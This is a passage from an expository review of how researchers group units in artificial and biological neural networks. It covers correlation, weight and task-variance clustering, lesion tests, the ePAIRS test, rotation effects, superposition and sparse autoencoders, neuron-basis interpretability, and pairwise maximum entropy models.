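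Training produced the agreement among the upstream measures, but this agreement was weak in networks trained with little dropout and small weight penalties. Even two upstream measures may therefore give different results for a lightly regularised network.

Dropout raised $Q$ more than anything else Lange and colleagues tried, especially for the upstream measures, while the number of clusters barely changed. They had predicted that dropout would lower modularity by spreading each function over many units. They concluded that dropout makes the units within a cluster behave like near-copies of one another. Copies make a signal less likely to be lost during such training. If dropout switches off each unit half the time, a signal carried by three copies is lost only one time in eight, compared with half the time for a signal carried by one unit.

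A high $Q$ can therefore mean that a layer contains several sets of duplicates, rather than parts that do different jobs. The researchers say that this kind of modularity has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "module". They also doubt that recognising digits can be usefully divided into separate jobs, so upstream and downstream clusters might match more closely on a task with clearer parts.

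### Clustering by weights

Researchers can also group units without recording any activity. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph in which the strength of each link is the absolute value of the weight between two units. Units in the same layer have no direct link, so the clusters span layers, whereas Lange and colleagues clustered each layer separately.

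Filan and colleagues looked for the division with the lowest normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{W(c,\bar{c})}{\mathrm{vol}(c)}$$

Here $W(c,\bar{c})$ is the total weight of the links that leave cluster $c$, and $\mathrm{vol}(c)$ is the sum of the link weights of all its units. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters, $k$, gives the average share of a cluster's link weight that goes to other clusters.

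In the small network above, the eight links form a ring: input 1, A, output 1, C, input 2, D, output 2, B, and back to input 1. The best division into two clusters cuts the ring in half, with an n-cut of 0.5, and there are four ways to do this. Two put A with B, as the upstream measures do, and two put A with C, as the downstream measures do, so the weights support both groupings equally.

A trained network has some large and some small weights, which can produce clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks too. The table shows the average share of a cluster's link weight that connected it to other clusters in one set of experiments. The researchers pruned 90 percent of the weights from networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, then divided each network into ten clusters.

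| Training | Trained networks | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, no dropout | 71% | 74% |
| Digits, dropout | 67% | 74% |
| Clothing, no dropout | 70% | 73% |
| Clothing, dropout | 65% | 73% |

Of the 40 trained networks, 39 had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled versions. The difference is clearly not due to chance, but it is small, and about two thirds of the weight crossed between clusters. When the researchers divided each network into two clusters instead of ten, no network was significantly more clustered than its shuffled versions.

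They found the same tendency in six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained. Results for smaller convolutional image classifiers were mixed and depended on how the networks were trained.

Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters come from parts of a task that a network can do separately. They placed two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, so a 7 and an 8 should give 5. Other networks saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. Compared with their shuffled versions, the networks that added were more clustered, as the researchers had predicted. Their n-cuts were not lower in absolute terms, so the result only partly supports the idea.

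Dropout also made weights more clustered. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had already found that the n-cuts of networks trained with dropout barely overlapped with those of networks trained without it. Lange and colleagues suggest that near-copies may explain this too, since units that do the same thing need similar connections.

Clusters in weight graphs also depend on how the weights are scaled. In the small network, multiplying A's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but the best division now puts A and input 1 in one cluster and everything else in the other. Wang's later graph of GPT-2's attention heads extended weight-based grouping to language models and avoids this problem.

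Having few connections between parts of a network doesn't guarantee that they serve different functions. Lange and colleagues cite an experiment in which parts with extremely few connections between them did not always process different information.

### Task variance

Another approach is to group units by the tasks they take part in. In 2019, neuroscientists introduced a measure for this called task variance. They trained one recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks that animals perform in laboratories, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. An extra input specified the current task.

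To calculate task variance, a researcher switches off any random noise, runs the network on every stimulus in a task, and computes the variance of each unit's activity across the stimuli. Each unit's variances are then divided by its largest one:

$$\hat{V}_{pi} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_s\left[h_i(s,p)\right]}{\max_q \mathrm{Var}_s\left[h_i(s,q)\right]}$$

Here $s$ is the stimulus, and $p$ and $q$ are tasks. If a unit has variances of 4, 3.6 and 0.1 in three tasks, its profile is 1, 0.9 and 0.025. Units with similar profiles go in the same cluster.

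The measure shows when a unit carries information about the stimulus, but not what that information is. Two units can have identical profiles even if one fires most for leftward stimuli, the other fires most for rightward stimuli, and their activities are negatively correlated. Normalising also gives a unit with variances of 0.04, 0.036 and 0.001 the same profile as the unit above, although its activity may vary too little to matter.

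The 2019 network had about 15 clusters. Switching off one of them mainly impaired tasks that required a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus. Two others were specialised for decisions, one for each of the network's two kinds of stimulus.

The researchers then trained networks with 256 combinations of design choices. The activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its activity, had the largest effect on the number of clusters. More than 80 percent of networks with functions that cannot go below zero and have no upper limit formed more than five clusters. With functions that level off, about 80 percent formed only two, the minimum the procedure allowed.

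Clustering also depended on whether networks learned tasks together or one after another. For two tasks A and B, the researchers calculated $(V_A - V_B)/(V_A + V_B)$ for each unit, where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are its variances in the two tasks before normalisation. This is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. For two similar decision tasks, networks that learned all the tasks together had separate groups of units near −1, 0 and 1. Neurons recorded in the frontal cortex of a monkey doing similar tasks formed one broad group around 0. In networks that learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protects earlier learning, the units were distributed more like the monkey's neurons. Sharply separated clusters may therefore come partly from practising every task at once, which animals rarely do.

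### Clusters that match shared computations

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks and divided each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response. They calculated task variance separately for each period, because a unit might help with memory but not with the response.

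Next, they sorted units with similar profiles into a tree and cut it at the level that best separated the clusters. They sorted the task periods the same way. One network of 128 units had 26 clusters, or about five units per cluster.

The clusters of units matched computations that several tasks shared, though some served a single task with unusual requirements. One cluster was active when the network responded from memory, and others were active when it had to respond as soon as a stimulus appeared. Trained networks with different designs showed similar relationships between task periods, and untrained networks resembled the trained ones less, so the pattern came from learning the tasks rather than from the inputs alone.

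To find out what the clusters did, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are states where the network's activity would stay constant as long as its inputs did. Without noise, a fixed point $h^*$ satisfies

$$h^* = \sigma\left(W_{\text{rec}}h^* + W_{\text{in}}u + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, $u$ is the input, $W_{\text{rec}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ are the recurrent and input weights, and $b$ is a constant for each unit. To remember a direction, a network used a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. When the time came to respond, the ring rotated so that the output weights could read it. Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable pattern like this a dynamical motif.

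They then switched off clusters for whole trials:

| Cluster switched off | Tasks it was expected to impair |
|---|---|
| Delayed response | Tasks with a response after a delay |
| Opposite direction | Tasks that require the opposite direction |
| Stimulus type 1 | Decisions about type 1 stimuli |
| Stimulus type 2 | Decisions about type 2 stimuli |
| Category memory | Tasks that require remembering a category |
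| Direction memory | Tasks that require remembering an exact direction |

The damage was largely limited to the expected tasks, which the fixed points help explain. Removing the delayed-response cluster hardly changed them during the stimulus, but during the response the ring no longer rotated far enough for the output weights to read it out. For the two memory lesions, the researchers had to combine two neighbouring clusters. They acknowledge that where they cut the tree is arbitrary, so 26 is not necessarily the true number of parts.

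Networks could also reuse motifs in a new task. Driscoll and colleagues first trained networks on two tasks, one that required responding in the opposite direction and one that required remembering a direction. They then trained only the weights from the new task's input on a task that combined the two. These networks learned it about as quickly as networks that had practised all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never practised responding in the opposite direction learned it much more slowly, and some failed.

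### Clusters that don't line up with units

Networks with the tanh activation function, which gives values between −1 and 1, seemed to have no such clusters, because most of their units varied in many tasks. But the similarities between task periods had much the same pattern as in the other networks, so Driscoll and colleagues concluded that the clusters lay in directions of activity space that combined many units.

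For example, suppose a network needs a signal $m_1$ in task 1 and a separate signal $m_2$ in task 2. Each signal could have its own unit, or one unit could carry $(m_1+m_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and another $(m_1-m_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The second arrangement carries the same information with the same total squared activity, but each unit varies equally in both tasks. Clustering by task variance would therefore group the two units together, even though the signals remain separate.

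The mixed arrangement requires negative activity. A network whose units cannot go below zero would have to add a constant to the second unit. Driscoll and colleagues penalised high activity during training, so adding that constant would increase the penalty, which favours giving each signal its own units.

Shared computations in brains may also correspond to directions in neural activity space rather than to groups of neurons. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks. The monkeys' brains represented relevant information in the same subspaces of neural activity across several tasks, but used those subspaces differently in each task. A search for clusters of single neurons could miss this organisation.

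### When the task changes in a language model

Language models perform many tasks with the same weights. *Modular cognitive architecture emerges in large language models* (Han and colleagues, 2026) found that tasks in the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, share more task-relevant units than tasks in different domains. But a unit involved in two tasks may do something different in each.

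In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this by changing the question while keeping the facts the same. Each prompt stated whether there was a link from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One question was whether both links on the path from A to C through B were present, and another was whether the direct link from A to C was present.

The researchers selected three attention heads at different depths in each of five models. They shifted a head's output by two standard deviations in either direction and measured the effect on a later site, either another head or the residual stream:

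$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+}-z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the standardised activities of the later site after the positive and negative shifts, and $\delta$ is 2. In the smallest model, changing the question more than doubled the earliest head's influence on the latest head, from 0.011 to 0.024. The earliest head's influence on the middle head went from −0.0145 to 0.001.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers also changed the task without changing the text. When the prompt asked whether fact 1 was true, they added a vector to the model's early activity that made it answer about fact 2 instead. The reverse edit worked too. Together, the edits changed the answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

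The table shows the average squared change in the output of Gemma's latest selected head when the researchers changed each fact:

| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 16.42 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 16.75 |
| After the edit | 0.14 | 16.67 | 0.14 | 16.95 |

If a researcher had labelled this a "fact 1" head, the label would have been wrong after the edit. Task variance would probably not reveal the change, because the head varies by about the same total amount in both cases.

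A broader label, "answer head", might still be correct for both questions. The researchers selected heads whose activity distinguished true answers from false ones, and recorded them at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A head that represents the answer will respond to whichever fact determines it.

Heads might also stay in the same cluster when the task changes. Mohapatra and Bassett scored every head from −1 to 1 according to how far its responses moved towards the newly relevant fact. In the late layers, the median score was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. If most late heads switch together, they could stay correlated with one another while the facts they respond to change. Mohapatra and Bassett did not sort heads into clusters, but this could be tested directly by calculating correlations separately for each task and comparing the resulting clusters.

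A map of influence made during one task may also be unreliable in another, though how much the task matters varies greatly between models. For each prompt, the researchers used small changes in the middle head to predict how the latest head would respond to a changed fact. Using measurements from the current task instead of an average over both tasks reduced the squared error by 54 percent in Gemma but only 5 percent in Qwen.

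### What a lesion can prove

If switching off a cluster impairs some tasks and spares others, the network needs those units only for the impaired tasks. But the impaired tasks may just be harder, so that any damage would affect them first. Driscoll and colleagues' lesions for the two stimulus types help rule this out, because each impaired decisions that the other spared.

Such a result doesn't show that the cluster performs the computation. Suppose a unit's activity always stays between 4.9 and 5.1, and a later unit responds only when its total input exceeds 4. Setting the first unit to zero stops the later one from responding, so the first unit appears essential. Fixing it at its average of 5 changes almost nothing, which shows that it supplies a constant input rather than information about the stimulus.

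Setting units to zero can also push the rest of the network into states that never occurred in training, and the errors may come from those states. This was probably less of a problem for Driscoll and colleagues, because penalising activity keeps idle units close to zero. Random changes of the same size, like those Mohapatra and Bassett used, are a useful control.

Examining what a damaged network can still do also helps separate the steps of a task. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained recurrent networks to choose between goods that differed in quantity and probability. When they removed all the recurrent connections, the networks could no longer choose, but their activity still contained information about the value of each option. The researchers concluded that the input connections calculate values and the recurrent connections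 compare them, a distinction they could not have drawn from the drop in performance alone.

When a lesion has no effect, other units may be compensating. If an output depends on the larger activation of two identical units, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the signal. Networks trained with dropout are especially likely to contain such copies. Brains can also relearn after an injury, but a trained artificial network's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it, so any compensation must come from existing units and connections.

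A function can also be spread over so many components that changing one has little effect. Mohapatra and Bassett left their edit in place and restored the selected heads to their original outputs one at a time. These heads had switched almost entirely to the new fact, but restoring either of the two later ones reversed less than 2 percent of the change in the model's preference between the two answers.

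## Whether single units form groups at all

A clustering algorithm will divide units into groups even if they vary continuously. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the neurons in a brain area fall into distinct types. Some think they do, and that each type has its own function, such as identifying sounds or remembering them. Others think each neuron carries a random mixture of the task's variables, so single neurons have no natural grouping and only subspaces have a clear meaning.

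Neurons with mixed selectivity may or may not form groups. Churchland and Fusi distinguish categorical from category-free mixed selectivity. If half the neurons in an area respond to s + c and the other half to s − c, where s is the stimulus and c the choice, every neuron mixes two variables but there are still two types. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* lists sensory, prefrontal and motor areas where researchers have found mixed selectivity, and any of them could contain types.

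### The ePAIRS test

The ePAIRS test checks whether neurons' closest matches are more similar to them than random mixing would produce. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (Osako, Buschman and Sur, 2025) applied it to mice that heard two tones, each high or low, and licked a spout if the tones matched. A one-second delay followed each tone. The mice had to remember the first tone during the first delay and could prepare their response during the second.

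The test has four steps:

1. Describe each neuron by a response vector. Osako and colleagues averaged a neuron's firing in four periods (the two tones and the later part of each delay) for each of the four possible pairs of tones. This gave 16 numbers, which they standardised for each neuron.
2. Calculate the angle between every two vectors. For each neuron, find the three nearest neighbours and take the median of the three angles.
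3. Draw simulated neurons from a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in 16 dimensions) with the same covariance as the real vectors, and repeat step 2 on them.
4. Compare the real and simulated angles with a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be larger than the other. Smaller angles in the real data are evidence of clusters.

The angle between the vectors of neurons $i$ and $j$ comes from

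$$\cos\theta_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}_j\rVert}$$

When each neuron's responses average zero, the cosine of the angle between two neurons' response profiles is their correlation. An angle of 37 degrees, for example, is a correlation of about 0.8.

When each neuron is described by only two numbers, its vector can point in any direction around a circle. If 60 neurons point in random directions, the average angle to the nearest neighbour is 180/60 = 3 degrees. If they form four bundles of 15, each 10 degrees wide, that average falls to about a third of a degree.

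The simulated neurons have to match the covariance of the real ones because neurons can crowd together without forming types. If most neurons respond more strongly to tones than to choices, their vectors will lie close to the tone axis. The simulated vectors crowd in the same way, so this crowding doesn't count as clustering in the test.

### Clusters in the mouse cortex

Osako and colleagues recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex. In both areas, the response vectors differed from the matched Gaussian (p < 0.001). Activity before the first tone showed no such difference, so the effect depended on the task. These p-values don't measure how strong the clustering was.

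To count the clusters, the researchers fitted mixtures of Gaussians and chose the number of clusters that best balanced fit against complexity. They found four clusters in the prefrontal area and three in the parietal area. These counts are less certain than the test result because the model treated the 16 numbers as independent within each cluster, so it may need several clusters to fit a single elongated cloud of neurons.

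One prefrontal cluster distinguished high from low tones while they played. Another, the memory cluster, encoded the remembered tone in the first delay and the planned response in the second. The prefrontal population used a shared subspace for both kinds of memory, since a classifier trained to decode the remembered tone could also decode the planned response. The memory cluster contributed strongly to these classifiers. In five of the seven clusters, the activity of neurons within the cluster fluctuated together more than that of neurons from different clusters.

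The researchers then trained a recurrent network of 450 units, 389 of which had to reproduce the activity of neurons from the two prefrontal clusters. Silencing the stimulus cluster impaired performance only during the tones, and silencing the memory cluster impaired it only during the delays. But the researchers had built the two clusters into the network, so this doesn't show that a mouse depends on these clusters. In the mice, they silenced whole areas rather than clusters.

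### Earlier evidence for and against types

*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reports strong clustering among 2,380 neurons in a part of the frontal cortex involved in valuing options. It measures the strength with an index from PAIRS, the test from which ePAIRS was developed:

$$\text{PAIRS} = \frac{\theta^{\text{random}}-\theta^{\text{data}}}{\theta^{\text{random}}}$$

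The angles are medians over neurons. The index is 0 if neurons are no closer to their neighbours than random vectors are, and 1 if every neuron is identical to its neighbours. It stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 whether the researchers used 2 neighbours or 39. They first reduced each neuron's responses to eight principal components. If they did not equalise the variances of these components, crowding along the largest ones would account for part of the index.

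Salimian, Grier and Kaufman also found types in a much larger sample of nearly 40,000 neurons, measured in the sensory and motor cortex of mice that were reaching for objects. The neurons formed four subpopulations, each spread across all the recorded areas.

In the broadest survey, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 14,000 neurons from 43 cortical regions of mice doing a decision task. Within a region, neurons formed clusters only in the primary sensory areas, and even there weakly. Pooling several regions produced clusters that reflected the brain's large-scale organisation. Pooling the layers of an artificial network could have the same effect. In Dalvi and colleagues' study of BERT and XLNet, for example, most clusters contained units from the same or neighbouring layers.

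Posani and colleagues also measured how many distinctions a simple readout could draw from each region. Suppose four conditions come from two yes-or-no variables, A and B. There are three ways to split the conditions into two pairs: by A, by B, or by whether A and B match. If every neuron responds to A alone or B alone, a weighted sum of their activity can make the first two splits but not the third. Neurons that respond to particular combinations make all three possible. Posani and colleagues found that this separability was close to its maximum in every region. They interpret this as a benefit of diverse neurons, but it doesn't rule out types, because four types of neuron, each responding to one condition, would also allow all three splits.

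Some of the disagreement may come from which neurons researchers record. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the neuroscientist Liam Paninski argues that researchers who lower a single electrode into the brain can overlook quieter neurons that respond to many things. Osako and colleagues instead suggest that flexible tasks favour clusters, as they do in some trained recurrent networks. In their own task, the same first tone can lead to either response, depending on the second tone. According to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Posani's group also wants to test whether neurons become more specialised in some tasks than in others. At present, types seem to be real in some areas and tasks, but a researcher can't assume that they exist.

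### How a rotation hides clusters

Whether units look specialised also depends on the axes. Here is a population of two units that encode a stimulus s and a choice c, each either 1 or −1, together with the same activity after a 45-degree rotation:

| | s = 1, c = 1 | s = 1, c = −1 | s = −1, c = 1 | s = −1, c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: s | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unit 2: c | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
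| Rotated unit 1: (s + c)/√2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Rotated unit 2: (s − c)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

Before the rotation, each unit encodes a different variable. Afterwards, each encodes an equal mix of both, but together the units still carry the same information, as in Driscoll and colleagues' tanh networks.

Rotation can also change correlations. In the table, the two units have a correlation of zero before and after the rotation. If s took the values 2 and −2 instead, the original units would still have a correlation of zero, but the rotated ones would have a correlation of 0.6.

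In larger populations, a rotation can remove clusters. Suppose 50 units copy s and 50 copy c. ePAIRS would easily detect the two clusters. After a random rotation of all 100 units, each new unit would carry a random mixture of s and c, so there would be no clusters.

A researcher can also keep the same units and rotate the variables, describing each unit by its response to s + c and s − c. This doesn't affect ePAIRS, because the angles between the vectors stay the same, but it does affect some other tests. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* plots each neuron's weights for two activity patterns as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Peaks at 0 and 90 degrees indicate specialised neurons, and a flat distribution indicates random mixing. If the variables were s + c and s − c, the two specialists in the table would both lie at 45 degrees.

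An artificial network applies its activation function to each unit separately, which gives the unit axes a special role. A transformer's residual stream has no such function. If the model normalises this vector only by its length, a researcher could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the output. Clusters of its individual numbers therefore depend on axes that the architecture doesn't require. Training can still make some of these axes important, as Zheng and colleagues found when they set the most connected numbers in a layer's output to zero.

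### Comparisons that ignore rotation

Representational similarity analysis compares two populations without matching their units. A researcher calculates the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs, does the same for the second population, and correlates the two lists of distances. In the table, the rotation leaves every distance unchanged. For example, the patterns for the first two conditions stay 2 apart, and those for the first and last conditions stay 2.83 apart. The analysis therefore cannot distinguish the specialists from the mixed units. Rotation preserves straight-line distances exactly, but it can change another measure that some researchers use, 1 minus the correlation between patterns.

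Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common alternative for comparing layers of artificial networks. If $X$ and $Y$ are the activity matrices of two populations for the same inputs, with each row's average subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert YX^{\top}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the sum, up to a constant that cancels, of the squared covariances between each unit in one population and each unit in the other. The denominator multiplies the square roots of the same sums computed within each population, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the table's original and rotated units, the numerator is 32 and the denominator is √32 × √32, so the CKA is 1. Comparing the original pair with unit 1 alone gives 0.71.

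CKA starts from the same covariances as many clustering methods, but it adds them up and so discards which units they came from. Two networks can therefore have a CKA of 1 even if one has clear clusters of units and the other has none.

### Superposition and learned features

Interpretability researchers have a similar debate about mixed neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are a poor unit for understanding a network because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

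The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activity space. For example, two units can hold three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only feature 1 is active, projecting the activity onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves only feature 1. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so superposition works best when features are rarely active together.

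Correlating the two units would reveal none of this. If the three features are equally common and equally strong, the correlation is exactly zero, even though features 2 and 3 each involve both units.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It is a second network, trained to rebuild an activity vector $x$ from a much longer list of features $f$, most of which are zero:

$$f = \max(0,\,W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

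Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k f_k$. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises active features. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. Anthropic later scaled the method from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

Researchers can cluster features instead of units. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped features of a small Gemma model by how often they were active in the same stretch of text. One of their measures was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation applied to on-off data. If two features are each active in 10 of 100 stretches and coincide in 5, their phi coefficient is 0.44. Features for mathematics and code formed a cluster that the researchers compared to a lobe of the brain. Features that were active together also tended to point in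 more similar directions than they would in a random arrangement.

The cluster for mathematics and code may reflect the texts more than the model, because word counts would also separate code from ordinary prose. The similar directions are better evidence, since they come from the autoencoder's weights. Training an autoencoder can also hide co-activation, because the penalty on active features favours merging two features that always occur together, which removes the pair before clustering. Summary scores for autoencoders often can't distinguish learned computation from artefacts, so feature clusters also need a null model, such as the same analysis on a network with random weights.

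### The return to single neurons

Several studies in 2026 argued that researchers had stopped analysing individual neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the units of a transformer are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers can therefore use the units to trace how a model produces an answer, without training a second network.

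Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example, a circuit that seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, but now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. InceptionV1 also had architectural problems that made its late layers hard to interpret. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the design without changing the network's size or training data, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than for combinations of unrelated concepts.

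Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate "poles". Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata says these preliminary figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. Many apparent mixtures arose because a neuron's original job broadened during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

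If a neuron's two poles have different jobs, correlating raw activity can hide a relationship. Suppose neuron A has an activity of 1 for job 1 and −1 for job 2, while neuron B has an activity of 1 for both. Each job occurs on 10 percent of tokens, the jobs never overlap, and both neurons are otherwise silent. The correlation between A and B is then zero. If a researcher gives each of A's poles its own row, B has a correlation of 0.67 with both. Taking the absolute value of the original correlation wouldn't help, because it is zero.

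Neurons need not form groups even if each has one clear function. Suppose 100 units each respond only to their own concept. Their response vectors are all at right angles, so each unit's nearest neighbour is 90 degrees away. For 100 random vectors in 100 dimensions, the nearest neighbour would typically be about 75 degrees away. ePAIRS would detect a clear difference from random mixing, but the angles would be larger than expected by chance, whereas clustering makes them smaller. A researcher should therefore check the direction of the difference as well as the p-value.

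### Strong and weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested Cammarata's ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of units, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert units' activations to zero at each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

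Correlations give weight to activity that barely affects the output. Suppose two units each have independent background activity with a variance of 1, and both jump by 10 on the same 1 percent of tokens. Their strong activations coincide, but their correlation is only about 0.5 because the background makes up half of each unit's variance. A researcher could set weak activations to zero before correlating, ideally after checking how much this raises the model's loss.

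inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many units. Larger models therefore use a smaller fraction of their units at once, but there are more active units to explain. The study also found that Tigges and colleagues' model keeps about 18 percent of its active units under their rule once the units of the always-active shared expert are included.

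The router can make units look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, units seemed very selective on the tokens the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. Correlations within an expert have the same problem, since they cover only the tokens that reach it. Units in different experts can share few tokens or none.

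### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can fire in unrelated contexts and still have the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

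Shone and Dunlap interpreted what neurons add to the residual stream and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons at different depths.

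These results favour grouping neurons by their outputs as well as their activity. A neuron's output is its activation $h_i$ multiplied by a fixed vector $\mathbf{w}_i$. The total variance that a set of neurons adds to the residual stream is

$$V = \sum_{i,j}\mathrm{cov}(h_i,h_j)\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)$$

Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and an output vector of length 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the vectors point the same way, the total variance of their summed output is 3.6. If the vectors are at right angles, it is 2, and if they point in opposite directions, it is only 0.4, because the outputs mostly cancel. A correlation matrix shows the same 0.8 in all three cases.

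Groups can still be necessary even when single neurons are interpretable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used individual neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. There is stronger evidence against relying on single neurons in AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's principal components were easier to interpret than its neurons and explained what the network does more completely.

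## Predicting whole-population activity from pairwise correlations

Most of the grouping methods above start from correlations between pairs of units, which can miss structure that involves three or more. Suppose units A and B are each active half the time, independently of each other, and unit C is active whenever exactly one of them is. Every pair has a correlation of zero, but the states of any two units determine the state of the third. This dependence is called a higher-order correlation. To find out how much of this structure a real population contains, neuroscientists build a model using only the statistics of single neurons and pairs, then examine the errors in its predictions.

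### The least structured model

Researchers first divide a recording into short time bins and write $\sigma_i = 1$ if neuron $i$ fires in a bin and $\sigma_i = -1$ if it stays silent. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns of firing and silence. Many different probability distributions over these patterns would give every neuron the same average activity and every pair the same correlation. The pairwise maximum entropy model is the one with the highest entropy,

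$$S = -\sum_{\sigma} P(\sigma)\log_2 P(\sigma)$$

which measures how unpredictable the patterns are. Choosing the highest entropy keeps out any structure that the measurements don't require. The resulting distribution always has the form

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_i h_i\sigma_i + \sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j\right)$$

The bias $h_i$ sets how readily neuron $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if neurons $i$ and $j$ tend to do the same thing, given the states of all the others, and negative if they tend to do opposite things. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this formula as the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and influences the others. Using the same formula for neurons doesn't imply that they physically interact as atoms do.

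Suppose two neurons fire together in 2 percent of bins, are both silent in 85 percent, and each fire alone in 6.5 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of the two matching patterns and dividing by those of the two mismatched ones cancels the biases and leaves $e^{4J}$, so

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{0.02\times 0.85}{0.065^2} \approx 0.35$$

Each neuron fires in 8.5 percent of bins, so independent neurons would fire together in only 0.7 percent.

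The model always fits two neurons perfectly, because two averages and one correlation determine the probabilities of all four activity patterns. With three neurons, it can be wrong. For units A, B and C above, it would set every coupling to zero and give all eight patterns a probability of 1/8, but four of the patterns actually occur a quarter of the time each and the other four never occur.

For larger groups, a computer adjusts the biases and couplings until the model's averages and correlations match the data. With ten neurons, it can calculate the averages at each step by summing over all 1,024 possible patterns, but 100 neurons have about $10^{30}$ patterns, so it has to estimate the averages from random samples.

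### Correlation without interaction

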